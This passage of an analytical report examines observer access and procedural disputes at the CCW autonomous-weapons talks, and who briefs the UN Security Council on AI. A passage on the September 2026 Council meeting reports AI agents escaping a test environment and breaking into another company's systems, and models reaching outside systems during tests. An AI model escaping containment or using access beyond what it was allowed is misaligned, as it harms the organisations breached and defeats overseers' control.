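In July the parties argued about how to record the March meeting. Russia wanted the report to state that nobody had objected to the informal format and that the group had discussed substance only on 25 and 26 July, on the grounds that informal discussions did not count. Acheson (2022) recounts in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* that Russia objected when the United States suggested explaining why the March meeting had been informal. The adopted report mentions the informal format in one sentence, without giving a reason for it, and dates the discussion of the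 main agenda item to 25 and 26 July. It omits Russia's claim that nobody had objected, but it contains almost nothing about three days of debate.

That week Russia, with India's support, also challenged the right of NGOs to take part. On Friday 29 July the delegates reconvened to consider the final text only after five o'clock, so the chair had to release the interpreters and change rooms. Russia treated the resumed session as an informal meeting and wanted the NGOs to leave. Eleven states, including Pakistan, South Africa and the United States, defended them, and the chair let them stay, as he had the day before. Acheson's *Road to nowhere* (2022) adds that the report adopted that evening had lost nearly all its substance.

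Timing probably explains why Russia succeeded in March and failed in July. In March it only had to withhold consent to the agenda. By 29 July the group had adopted its agenda and confirmed its rules, so Russia had to overturn a decision by the chair. Under the 1979 rules, a chair's ruling on a point of order stands unless the meeting overrules it, which is hard when everyone has to agree. In the later disputes, Russia made its demands before the parties had confirmed the rules.

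### One statement each

According to *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023), Russia argued at the November 2023 annual meeting that observers should speak only in informal mode. The dispute took up almost all of the first day.

A year later Russia had a detailed list of conditions, under which observers could attend formal plenaries and submit working papers. Each could speak once, informally, in a separate segment after states had finished discussing every substantive item, and had to do so "in a nonpoliticized manner". An NGO that wanted to comment on both mines and autonomous weapons would have to cover them in a single statement.

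At least eleven states rejected Russia's proposal. Austria argued that delegates could already raise a point of order if a speaker made political remarks, so the proposal would do more harm than the problem it addressed. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so drastically, since its job was only to confirm them. Niger, which suffers from the weapons the treaty covers, was dismayed to be discussing procedure at all. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that several hours of closed consultations produced no agreement, and the meeting continued informally without UN Web TV coverage.

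The parties disagreed about how their final report should describe the change to working informally. Russia wanted the report to state that the parties had decided on the change, while most speakers regarded it as a practical arrangement by the chair. The final version records that the chair proposed it and nobody objected, "without setting a precedent for the future".

Observers lost the webcast but could still speak. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists the ICRC and three NGOs after the last state in the main debate. Russia therefore got much of the informality and some of the speaking order it had asked for. It did not get the restriction on content, and the EU still condemned its war in Ukraine during the informal debate. Russia was not alone in separating observers from states that year. Human Rights Watch complained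 that this also happened in the GGE's informal consultations between sessions.

Russia repeated its conditions in November 2025, before the annual conference on explosive remnants of war. In *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации* (2025), a working paper containing its delegate's speech, Russia added that the confirmation of the rules would lapse if the other parties ignored these conditions.

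Two days later, the annual meeting of all CCW parties, scheduled for three days, lasted 31 minutes. Its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had accepted the job on the understanding that the meeting would be shorter. Delegates skipped the general debate, so neither states nor observers had their usual opportunity to speak. Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025) also notes that the Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president for the 2026 review conference. Varella was not surprised that few wanted the job after so many procedural disputes.

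### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties to the two protocols held their annual conferences on 12 and 13 November 2026, just before the review conference. Russia would not accept the agenda, rules of procedure or organisation of work at either conference unless the other parties agreed to limit observers. Both conferences ended without an agenda.

Russia again wanted observers to speak in a single segment at the end of the day. This time it added that the whole segment had to stop if any party complained of a political statement. Suppose the EU, the ICRC and the small NGO from Maputo are due to speak in that order. If the EU mentions Ukraine and Russia complains, the other two lose their turns.

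Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, called this "a prospective veto" over observers' statements. Germany and other EU members argued that letting one delegation end the segment would "upend the powers" of the president. The United Kingdom thought that moving observers to the end of the day implied that they had nothing to add. The United States and Panama also objected to the conditions.

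Diplomats failed to find a compromise over the weekend, and on Monday 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference as well. The talks then went off camera. As in 2024, delegates discussed the substance without having settled the procedure.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that humanitarian law already covered autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

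The delegates drafted the new mandate behind closed doors, with the text on a screen. Løvold reconstructed how it changed:

| When | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main parts in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
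| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

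Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions. By two in the morning they had given up any guarantee that the result would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

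The GGE now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and his foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The earlier mandates partly support Thöni. The group's task went from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026, so it now has to produce a whole text. But the parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, and any party can still block them from adopting the result as law.

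### Russia's reasons and the case for privacy

Russia's complaint about the EU has a factual basis. The EU has attended as an observer since the first review conference in 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. All 27 member states are parties to the CCW and can speak for themselves, so the EU's statements give them an additional voice. A government criticized in these statements could reasonably ask whether observer status is meant for this.

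However, Russia's conditions would have prevented little of the criticism it faced. At the 2024 meeting, 46 states jointly expressed concern that it was violating its obligations under the CCW, and limits on observers would not have stopped them from speaking. Much of the criticism also concerned the treaty's own subject matter, including the EU's remarks on mines and incendiary weapons. A ban on "politicised" statements would make it hard for observers to discuss whether parties obey the treaty.

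Russia also argues that chapter 10 is vague and that a single segment would save time. The first point is fair, given how differently Russia and Austria read the chapter. The second is weak because the dispute over the rules has itself taken so much time. It used up most of a six-hour day, while the four observers at the end of the 2024 debate would have taken forty minutes if each had spoken for ten.

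Experts probably did have difficulty travelling from Moscow in March 2022, a problem familiar to many NGOs. But turning off the webcast did not help the absent experts, and it prevented both them and officials in other capitals from following the talks remotely.

A more general argument for limiting access is that negotiators need privacy. Delegates are freer to make concessions if they can try them out without being quoted the next morning, and they have less reason to make speeches when there is no outside audience. The drafters of the 1979 rules seem to have partly accepted this argument when they made working groups private as a rule. The last night of the 2026 conference also partly supports it, because governments that had publicly demanded a binding treaty quickly gave up one phrase after another. The treaty's supporters saw these concessions as the drawback of privacy.

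Privacy does not justify the limits on observers' speaking that Russia proposed from 2024 onwards, though it is a reason to close a drafting session or stop a webcast. Observers would still have been in the plenary, listening to everything, so the limits would have affected only what the delegates heard.

### Whether the limits changed the outcome

Well before these disputes, parties had failed to start treaty negotiations. In November 2018, Russia and a few others blocked a move to higher-level talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*. The Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 also ended without a move to treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers for thwarting a majority of governments, and the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* names Russia and the United States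 among the opponents.

Later meetings do not show that better access for observers led to stronger texts. In July 2022 NGOs stayed in the room to the end, and the report still lost its substance. In November 2023 the parties spent most of a day arguing over observers but still gave the GGE its mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, a step forward from 2021. These are only a few meetings, and the war in Ukraine changed relations between the parties over the same period, so the comparison alone cannot show whether access affected the texts.

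A government's position on observers is a poor guide to its position on autonomous weapons. The United States defended the NGOs' presence at the talks in July 2022 and opposed Russia's conditions in 2024 and 2026, but it also resisted a binding treaty.

Majority voting would probably have changed the result in 2026, even with every limit on observers that Russia wanted. A two-thirds majority of the 128 parties is 86, so the 98 states in the campaign's count would have been enough even if a dozen of them were outside the treaty. Some of those states were only open to negotiations and might not have voted for them, but the margin is large. Under consensus, a Russian delegation without instructions to negotiate would have refused no matter how freely observers spoke.

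Limits on observers could still have mattered by causing delay. The March 2022 dispute took up two of the GGE's ten days that year, and the 2026 dispute disrupted the opening of a five-day conference. Lost time benefits governments that are content with the existing law. An extra day in November 2026 might have given Moscow time to send new instructions, although there is no sign that it wanted to.

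The closed sessions also made it harder for the public to see who was responsible. Anyone could watch a state object in an open session on UN Web TV, but the account of the last night of the 2026 talks depends largely on a journalist from an advocacy group and on what delegates told each other in the corridors. A government that fears embarrassment at home has less to lose when sessions are closed. Embarrassment was unlikely to move Russia, however, because it had opposed a treaty in public for years and had blocked the agenda on camera at the opening session.

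The consensus rule therefore explains the weak mandate much better than the limits on observers do. It also explains how Russia could impose some of those limits, because one party can block the adoption of the agenda and the rules of procedure until the others make concessions.

A serious argument for consensus is that it keeps the countries that develop autonomous weapons in the talks. In 2024 Brazil, which wants a treaty, acknowledged the advantage of having all the major stakeholders in the GGE but said this did not excuse indefinite delay. Two years later Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, like the ones that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Its participants could write their own rules on voting and observers, but Russia and the United States would probably stay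 away.

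## Side events, New York consultations and the arguments heard on autonomous weapons

Russia's conditions concerned what observers could say in formal meetings. Outsiders also reach diplomats at lunchtime talks in the same building, in online consultations with the GGE's chair and at UN Headquarters in New York.

### Side events in Geneva

An NGO that wants to hold a side event at a GGE session asks the CCW's secretariat for a room. Another office at the UN's Geneva headquarters lends rooms to NGOs with consultative status but does not arrange side events, according to the United Nations Office at Geneva's *Procedure for NGOs in consultative status with ECOSOC*. This arrangement suits groups without that status. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Side Event Registration Form* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the treaty's support staff confirm an event if a room is free and the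 timetable allows.

Organisers usually open their events to all delegates, and many serve food because the events take place before the morning session or over lunch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Way Forward to a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2017), a flyer for one event, advertised sandwiches. Organisers can also attract governments by inviting them to speak on the panel. When the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held an event on biased weapons in March 2025, its speakers came from Panama, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the ICRC.

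An NGO can find it awkward to prepare for an event on the opening day. According to UNODA's *Aide Mémoire 16th Annual Conference of Protocol V* (2022), government delegates could collect their badges a business day earlier than NGO representatives.

For March 2026, UNODA lists three side events, organised by an independent research institute, a UN research institute (UNIDIR) and a campaign coalition. It lists four more for the session that began in August:

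| Session | Organiser | Subject | Risk framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | SIPRI, with Canada's defence department | Legal requirements in the purchase of military AI | Humanitarian law |
| March | UNIDIR | A field manual on applying the laws of war | Humanitarian law |
| March | Stop Killer Robots | Ten years of CCW talks and the next step | Humanitarian law and dignity |
| August–September | Stop Killer Robots | Humanitarian and rights concerns missing from the talks | Humanitarian law and rights |
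| August–September | UNIDIR | Four workshops on battlefield scenarios | Humanitarian law |
| August–September | PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation | What European and Korean AI laws imply for human control | Humanitarian law and rights |
| August–September | Stop Killer Robots | A conversation with investors | Possibly corporate power, judging by the title |

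All three March events treated autonomous weapons as a problem of humanitarian law, but they focused on different remedies. The SIPRI event looked at how armed forces could meet their legal obligations when they buy AI, and the UNIDIR event looked at how they could apply the law in realistic situations. Both were compatible with the view that existing law is sufficient. Only the Stop Killer Robots event pressed for action on new rules. None of the three was about loss of control of advanced AI or unequal access to it.

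The coalition held none of the six side events that UNODA lists for 2025, but a single year is not enough to judge its presence. INHR, an organisation that brings together military and legal experts from rival powers, held one of the six, and the speakers included experts from China, Russia, India and the United States. UNODA's lists do not give attendance, so it is unclear how many delegations each event reached.

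During the March 2026 session, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70. Stop Killer Robots held a lunchtime event that Wednesday, but the event alone probably does not explain the increase. The additional states included a group of African states, and governments seldom coordinate a joint position that quickly.

### Slaughterbots

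The GGE met for the first time on 13 November 2017. That day Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, showed a film called *Slaughterbots* at a side event organised by the campaign. In the film, which the Future of Life Institute produced, swarms of small drones use facial recognition to pick out people and kill them with explosives, without human guidance.

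The film reached the public. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, calls it central to the media coverage during the two weeks of CCW meetings. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part in the talks, mentions reports by CNN and a Swiss newspaper and says that the film set the tone of the public debate while delegations inside the building were debating the basics.

There is much less evidence that the film affected delegates. Brazil and Iraq first called for a ban that Monday, but in the morning's general debate, probably before the screening. Their diplomats could have already seen the film, which had gone online shortly before the meeting, though governments normally settle such positions well in advance. Uganda called for a ban on Friday. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States remained opposed.

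Wareham's report credits the film with publicity but does not connect it with any government's change of position, although she coordinated the campaign at the time and had strong reason to say the film had changed minds.

### The chair's consultations with observers

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, worked from a "rolling text", a draft of possible treaty elements that he revised during the talks. Between sessions he consulted individual delegations and held separate group meetings for the treaty's parties and for observers. He announced the same arrangement for the last months of the mandate, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the March 2026 session.

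At the online meeting for observers on 28 January 2026, he explained what he had changed in each part of the draft. Acheson reports that participants wanted the draft to require legal reviews, testing and training rather than only recommend them. Some also wanted to restore earlier language on predictable and traceable systems. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) endorses comments that Stop Killer Robots had just made and adds a few of its own.

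The parties had their own meeting and did not necessarily hear these arguments, whose influence depended largely on what the chair did with them. He also wanted to finish the text that year and urged delegations not to raise new ideas. The format was good for improving a clause already in the draft, but not for adding a missing subject.

The separation continued when the delegates met in Geneva that March. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) notes that informal consultations took place without civil society on Tuesday and Thursday evenings. NGOs could speak during the open sessions, but they were not there to answer objections in the evening.

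### Two days in New York

The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold its own consultations on autonomous weapons. The consultations took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025.

Resolution 79/62 opened the New York meeting to the "full participation" of all UN members, observer states, international organisations, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry. In Geneva, by contrast, the 65 or more UN members outside the CCW can attend only as observers.

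According to Reaching Critical Will's *2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, admission worked much as it does in Geneva, except that only organisations without ECOSOC status had to describe their work. Organisations had to send a letter by 30 April, and UNODA processed the requests. The instructions mention no stage at which states could object.

Ninety-six states took part. The organisers divided the two days into sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and observers spoke in all of them. Some of the expert briefers came from the ICRC, SIPRI and Stop Killer Robots. UNODA has published thirteen statements from civil society organisations at the meeting, not counting these briefings. Eleven came from Stop Killer Robots or its members, and the other two from Privacy International and a disarmament institute at Pace University.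 The resolution had invited industry, but no company is among the published speakers.

The sessions gave time to subjects that the GGE's mandate leaves aside:

- **Human rights.** Amnesty International argued that technologies used in autonomous weapons, such as remote biometric recognition, are often inaccurate or biased, and sometimes incompatible with human rights law. Privacy International was worried about personal data that armies and police obtain without consent and then use to target people.
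- **Policing and borders.** Speakers pointed out that police and border forces could use autonomous weapons outside any war, where humanitarian law does not apply but human rights law does.
- **Proliferation.** Many states, particularly from the Global South, feared that the weapons would spread to armed groups and make it easier to start a war. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* also records concern that they would widen the gap between strong and weak armies.
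- **Ethics.** Costa Rica's ambassador warned of machines becoming "arbiters of life and death". Other speakers suggested duties to help victims and repair environmental damage.

UNIDIR proposed larger and more inclusive datasets to remedy biased systems. Acheson (2025) objects in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them* that this would give armies and police even more of people's data. A few delegations argued that states only needed to apply humanitarian law faithfully.

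Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any process parallel to the GGE. Australia, speaking for 21 states, said that work outside the GGE would be a step backwards.

The subjects differed more because of the mandates than because of the rules on observers. In den Bosch told the New York meeting that other initiatives could cover topics the GGE did not discuss in detail, because the group had a narrow mandate, a sense of urgency and few meeting days (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Many of the same NGOs spoke in both cities. Two weeks after the New York meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW Group of Governmental Experts Online Consultations* (2025) repeated the points about human rights and law enforcement to the chair, and criticized his draft for dealing only with humanitarian law in armed conflict.

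The New York consultations had a wider audience and agenda than the GGE, but no power to negotiate. The resolution asked participants only to improve the international community's understanding of autonomous weapons in a way that supported the GGE.

### Three arguments and the texts

Readers can follow individual demands over time through the versions of the chair's rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists full versions from November 2024 and May 2025, with partial revisions in between and afterwards. Further versions followed in December 2025 and June 2026, and the text then became part of the group's draft report. The rolling text's five "boxes" cover the definition of the weapons, existing law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and accountability.

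**Human control** is the campaign's central demand. In 2017 it already opposed weapons that select targets and use force without "meaningful human control". In May 2025, Human Rights Watch told the chair that a switch to stop the weapon gives meaningful control only if the operator has time to press it. It also said that limits set long before an attack cannot replace a judgement at the time, because the person responsible has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage as the situation changes.

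The May 2025 draft contained a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In den Bosch said he had proposed it because most delegations thought the necessary level of control depended on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch thought the need for control should instead limit the circumstances, so that armed forces use a weapon only where they can control it well enough. It recalled that supporters of cluster munitions had promised to use them against tanks in the desert, and that armies then used them in towns.

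In the December 2025 version, the chair moved the phrase from the box on existing law to the one on rules specific to autonomous weapons. This arguably helped the campaign, because it made control look less like a restatement of existing duties. But in March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations considered too weak.

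The draft included the word "control" but not "meaningful". The campaign may have helped to get "control" into the draft, but other sources explain the wording equally well. The ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General had jointly called for human control over the use of force in October 2023, as Spoljaric (2025) reminded the New York meeting in *Preserving human control over the use of force*. In 2025, eleven European states submitted a paper on the "human element" to the GGE. As early as 2017, nearly every state that spoke had agreed that people must keep some form of control. The qualifier "context-appropriate" was the chair's compromise, and the campaign had little reason to like it.

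**Algorithmic bias** is the risk that a system will perform worse on some groups of people or mistake them for targets. By May 2025, in den Bosch was describing measures against certain types of bias as a possible part of the text. The next full version, in December, strengthened the wording by replacing "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate". It also dropped a specific reference to AI models so that the measure would cover other sources of bias.

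At the January consultation, some observers asked for a clearer link between bias and the principle of distinction, which requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants. The measures on bias were in Box IV, which introduced them as additional to states' legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete that qualification, as part of its case for turning the text into a binding instrument.

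The campaign was also not alone in raising concerns about bias. SIPRI had devoted its March 2025 side event to the legal consequences of bias, and noted that a few states had already raised the matter. In New York, Costa Rica warned that biased algorithms could encode human prejudice, and Malawi feared killing driven by hatred of people's skin colour or gender. This evidence does not show who persuaded the chair to change the verbs.

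**A ban on weapons that target people** was never included in the text. Human Rights Watch complained about its absence in May 2025, observers asked for it again in January 2026, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) was still demanding it that August. The ICRC and many states also wanted it. The chair and the delegates had therefore heard this argument repeatedly, both from different kinds of observers and from governments with full participation rights.

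As with the 2026 mandate, opposition from military powers and the need for consensus are more likely explanations than a lack of access. In den Bosch warned in New York against a quick agreement that had little support from militarily significant states.

The campaign identified a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and a conference must be held if a majority of the parties, at least 65 states, agree. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. That text did not ban weapons that target people, so being ready to negotiate on it did not mean agreeing to such a ban.

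General Assembly resolution 79/62 widened the discussion of autonomous weapons but did not start treaty negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots called it a "small step". After the New York meeting, Stop Killer Robots asked states for a more ambitious resolution aimed at negotiations in 2026. In its August 2026 briefing, the coalition was still urging governments to begin them.

### The coalition and the groups outside it

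Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it represented over 270 organisations in more than 70 countries. In 2017 it had just over 65 members. A small organisation that joins can have its main demand presented in Geneva without paying to travel there.

The coalition's advantage comes partly from dividing the work among its members. At the November 2017 meetings, PAX presented a survey of European governments' positions, Article 36 explained how human control could feature in weapons reviews, and Amnesty International discussed the police. Campaigners held private meetings with at least fourteen delegations, including those of Russia and the United States, and Wareham met the chair regularly. Reaching Critical Will, which belongs to one of the campaign's founding organisations, produced six newsletters for delegates.

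This takes staff who can follow a draft line by line. During the session of August and September 2026, the coalition delivered separate statements on the definition of the weapons, on human control and on other numbered paragraphs, as Stop Killer Robots' *Research and resources* shows. Members can still speak for themselves, and ten did so in New York, including TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, and the campaign's Sri Lankan branch.

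A coalition as large as Stop Killer Robots has to emphasise what its members agree on. It also had unusual influence over how delegates at the New York meeting heard everyone else's views. The Secretary-General had received 29 submissions for his report on autonomous weapons from organisations, scientists and companies, and the campaign presented an overview of them to the delegates. The overview listed common principles, including meaningful human control and a binding treaty. It may have been fair, but an organisation that disagreed with the campaign would probably have preferred to present its own submission.

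Groups outside the coalition can apply for badges, ask for a room and join the chair's consultations on their own. Wareham wrote in 2018 that only states could submit working papers to the CCW, but the Human Flag Association got one onto the GGE's list in 2026. An organisation can also find a government to present its work. Brazil submitted a paper in 2025 on how the GGE could use a robotics standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

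Money and diplomatic contacts also help. The Future of Life Institute worked with Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Costa Rica on a two-hour reception at Nigeria House on the first evening of the New York consultations. Talking with diplomats at a reception may be more useful than giving a three-minute speech, though nobody has published a record of what the guests discussed.

In 2017 the chair's expert panels included people who did not need the campaign to get a place to speak. Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind supported a ban. Another panellist argued that autonomous weapons would cause less harm to civilians, which Egypt, Sierra Leone and an academic from Birmingham questioned. Governments thus heard an argument against the campaign's position in an official session.

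An organisation with an unfamiliar concern does best when it can attach that concern to a clause already under discussion. At the January 2026 consultation, one delegation asked for oversight of the supply chains behind autonomous weapons. The group from Maputo could have used that request to talk about the people who label training images. A group worried about loss of control could have raised its concern under the provision that a weapon must not "significantly" modify the limits of its own mission without human intervention. Some observers were already uneasy about the word "significantly", which would let a system make smaller changes by itself.

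## Security Council briefings and side events at UN Headquarters

Outsiders can address the UN Security Council only by invitation, which usually comes from the government presiding that month. Organisations cannot apply to speak, as they can at the Geneva weapons talks, where an NGO can register and ask for the floor, and the chair decides whether to grant it.

### How the Council invites a speaker

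The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that serve two-year terms. Under Rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, it may invite UN staff or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose". The rule sets no other test, so a professor or the head of a company qualifies as easily as an NGO with consultative status.

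By custom, the president of the Council proposes the briefers. The presidency changes every month, in English alphabetical order, and most presidents use it to hold one or two "signature events" on a subject they care about. *Letter dated 14 July 2023* (UN Security Council, 2023), in which the United Kingdom announced the first AI meeting, shows how much the president decides. It stated the theme and the date, four days away, and attached a British concept note to guide the discussion. When the United States presided over the next AI meeting, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began her briefing by thanking the American secretary of state for inviting her (Li, 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*).

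If a Security Council member objects to a proposed briefer, the Council votes on the invitation. The vote is procedural, so the invitation needs nine of the fifteen votes and the permanent members have no veto. In October 2020 Russia, as president, proposed José Bustani, a former head of the chemical weapons agency, and the Council voted the proposal down. A single objection therefore can't exclude an outside speaker, as it can under a no-objection procedure, but getting proposed is difficult.

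Council presidents differ in whom they propose as briefers. The NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security's *Protecting Participation* counts the women from civil society who briefed the Council each month. Brazil invited four in October 2023, China one in November and Ecuador five in December. Brazil and Ecuador had signed a pledge to invite such speakers. Three months are weak evidence because the agenda also changes from month to month, but given the pledge, the presidents' preferences probably contributed to the difference.

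### Who briefed the Council on AI

| Date | President | Outside briefers | What they emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark, Anthropic | Misuse and unpredictability |
| | | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Human extinction from superintelligence |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun, Meta | The benefits of AI |
| | | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University | The need for public-sector leadership |
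| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio, LawZero | Loss of control |
| | | Yejin Choi, Stanford University | Concentration of AI in a few companies and countries |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | AI agents that evade control |
| | | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Loss of control |
| | | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Loss of control and biological weapons |
| | | Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Risks and gaps in regulation |

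The meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), confirms that Clark and Zeng took part under rule 39. Clark told members that a system which improves scientists' understanding of biology could also help someone build a biological weapon, and that people keep finding unexpected uses for AI after its release (United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*). According to Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, Zeng wanted short-term and long-term strategies to prevent superintelligence from wiping out humanity. The Council therefore heard the most drastic version of the loss-of-control argument at its first meeting on AI, from a researcher at a Chinese state academy whom the British had invited, without any AI safety NGO needing a committee's approval to present it.

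The United States chose different briefers, LeCun and Li. LeCun expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually and thought it might bring "a new period of enlightenment for humanity", the United Nations reported. Li asked governments to lead research, work together and base their policies on evidence.

LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and have disagreed publicly for years about whether advanced AI threatens humanity. Both count equally as competent under Rule 39. The Council heard LeCun, who is more optimistic, when the United States held the presidency, and Bengio when South Korea and France did. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the 2025 debate and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the third 2018 winner, who shares Bengio's fears.

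France's reasons for the 2026 meeting included recent security incidents involving AI models. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached other organisations' systems during tests. In an account presented by Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, writes that these incidents led him to "summon" the companies' chief executives. However, rule 39 provides only for invitations.

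It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, find ways to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both also wanted to prevent any one company or country from holding too much of the power AI brings.

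At the same meeting, Bengio argued that the companies admit to catastrophic risks without offering convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their claim that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the ambassadors.

### What the governments did with it

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, cited the executives' statement to the Council that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and said "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to put the control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Governments rarely credit outsiders so openly, but Britain had called the first AI meeting three years earlier, so the executives were supporting a view it already held.

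A Nobel-level scientist and two of the most powerful men in the AI industry addressed ministers at the UN, but they did not change the US position, and the main disagreement remained. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global institutions. The Russian Federation's deputy ambassador agreed that people must stay in control of AI but wanted each state to decide how, and said any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus.

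Some members doubt that the Council should deal with AI governance. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece avoided taking a position on governance in their joint statement on AI at the end of 2025, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes to this disagreement. In 2026, France worked around the objection by arguing that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which falls more clearly under peace and security.

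The guest lists at the four meetings were narrow. Nine people filled ten places, with Bengio coming twice, and five represented companies. Bengio's LawZero is a non-profit research organisation, but nobody came from a campaign, a rights group or a union, and nobody worked in Africa or Latin America. At each meeting, at least one briefer had ties to the presiding country: Clark is British, LeCun and Li work in the United States, Choi was born in South Korea and Delangue is French. This may simply be because ministries find it easiest to call people they already know.

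Despite the narrow guest list, Council members heard about unequal access to AI from governments with a direct interest in it. Developing countries repeatedly said in the 2025 debate that they feared being left behind. Council members had no comparable source for the views of data workers.

Any member can also host an informal Arria-formula meeting without waiting for the presidency. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI, hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Greece, France and South Korea hosted another in April 2025, on the responsible use of AI and the diversion of its military capabilities. Other meetings have covered commercial spyware and ransomware attacks on hospitals. Members can therefore be willing to host meetings on present harms, particularly harms that also look like security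 threats.

The theme changed again in the autumn of 2026. In October, Greece held a debate on emerging technologies and maritime security. On 24 November, Latvia's president chaired a debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that "killer robots must have no place in our future", days after the Geneva conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)).

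*Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, criticises the Council for lacking structured access to technical expertise on AI. It recommends regular briefings because the permanent members would not agree on a new formal body. An informal expert group on technology, peace and security held its first meeting on 18 November 2026. If the group lasts, members may depend less on each Council president's contacts to find experts, though someone will still have to select them.

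### A room at Headquarters

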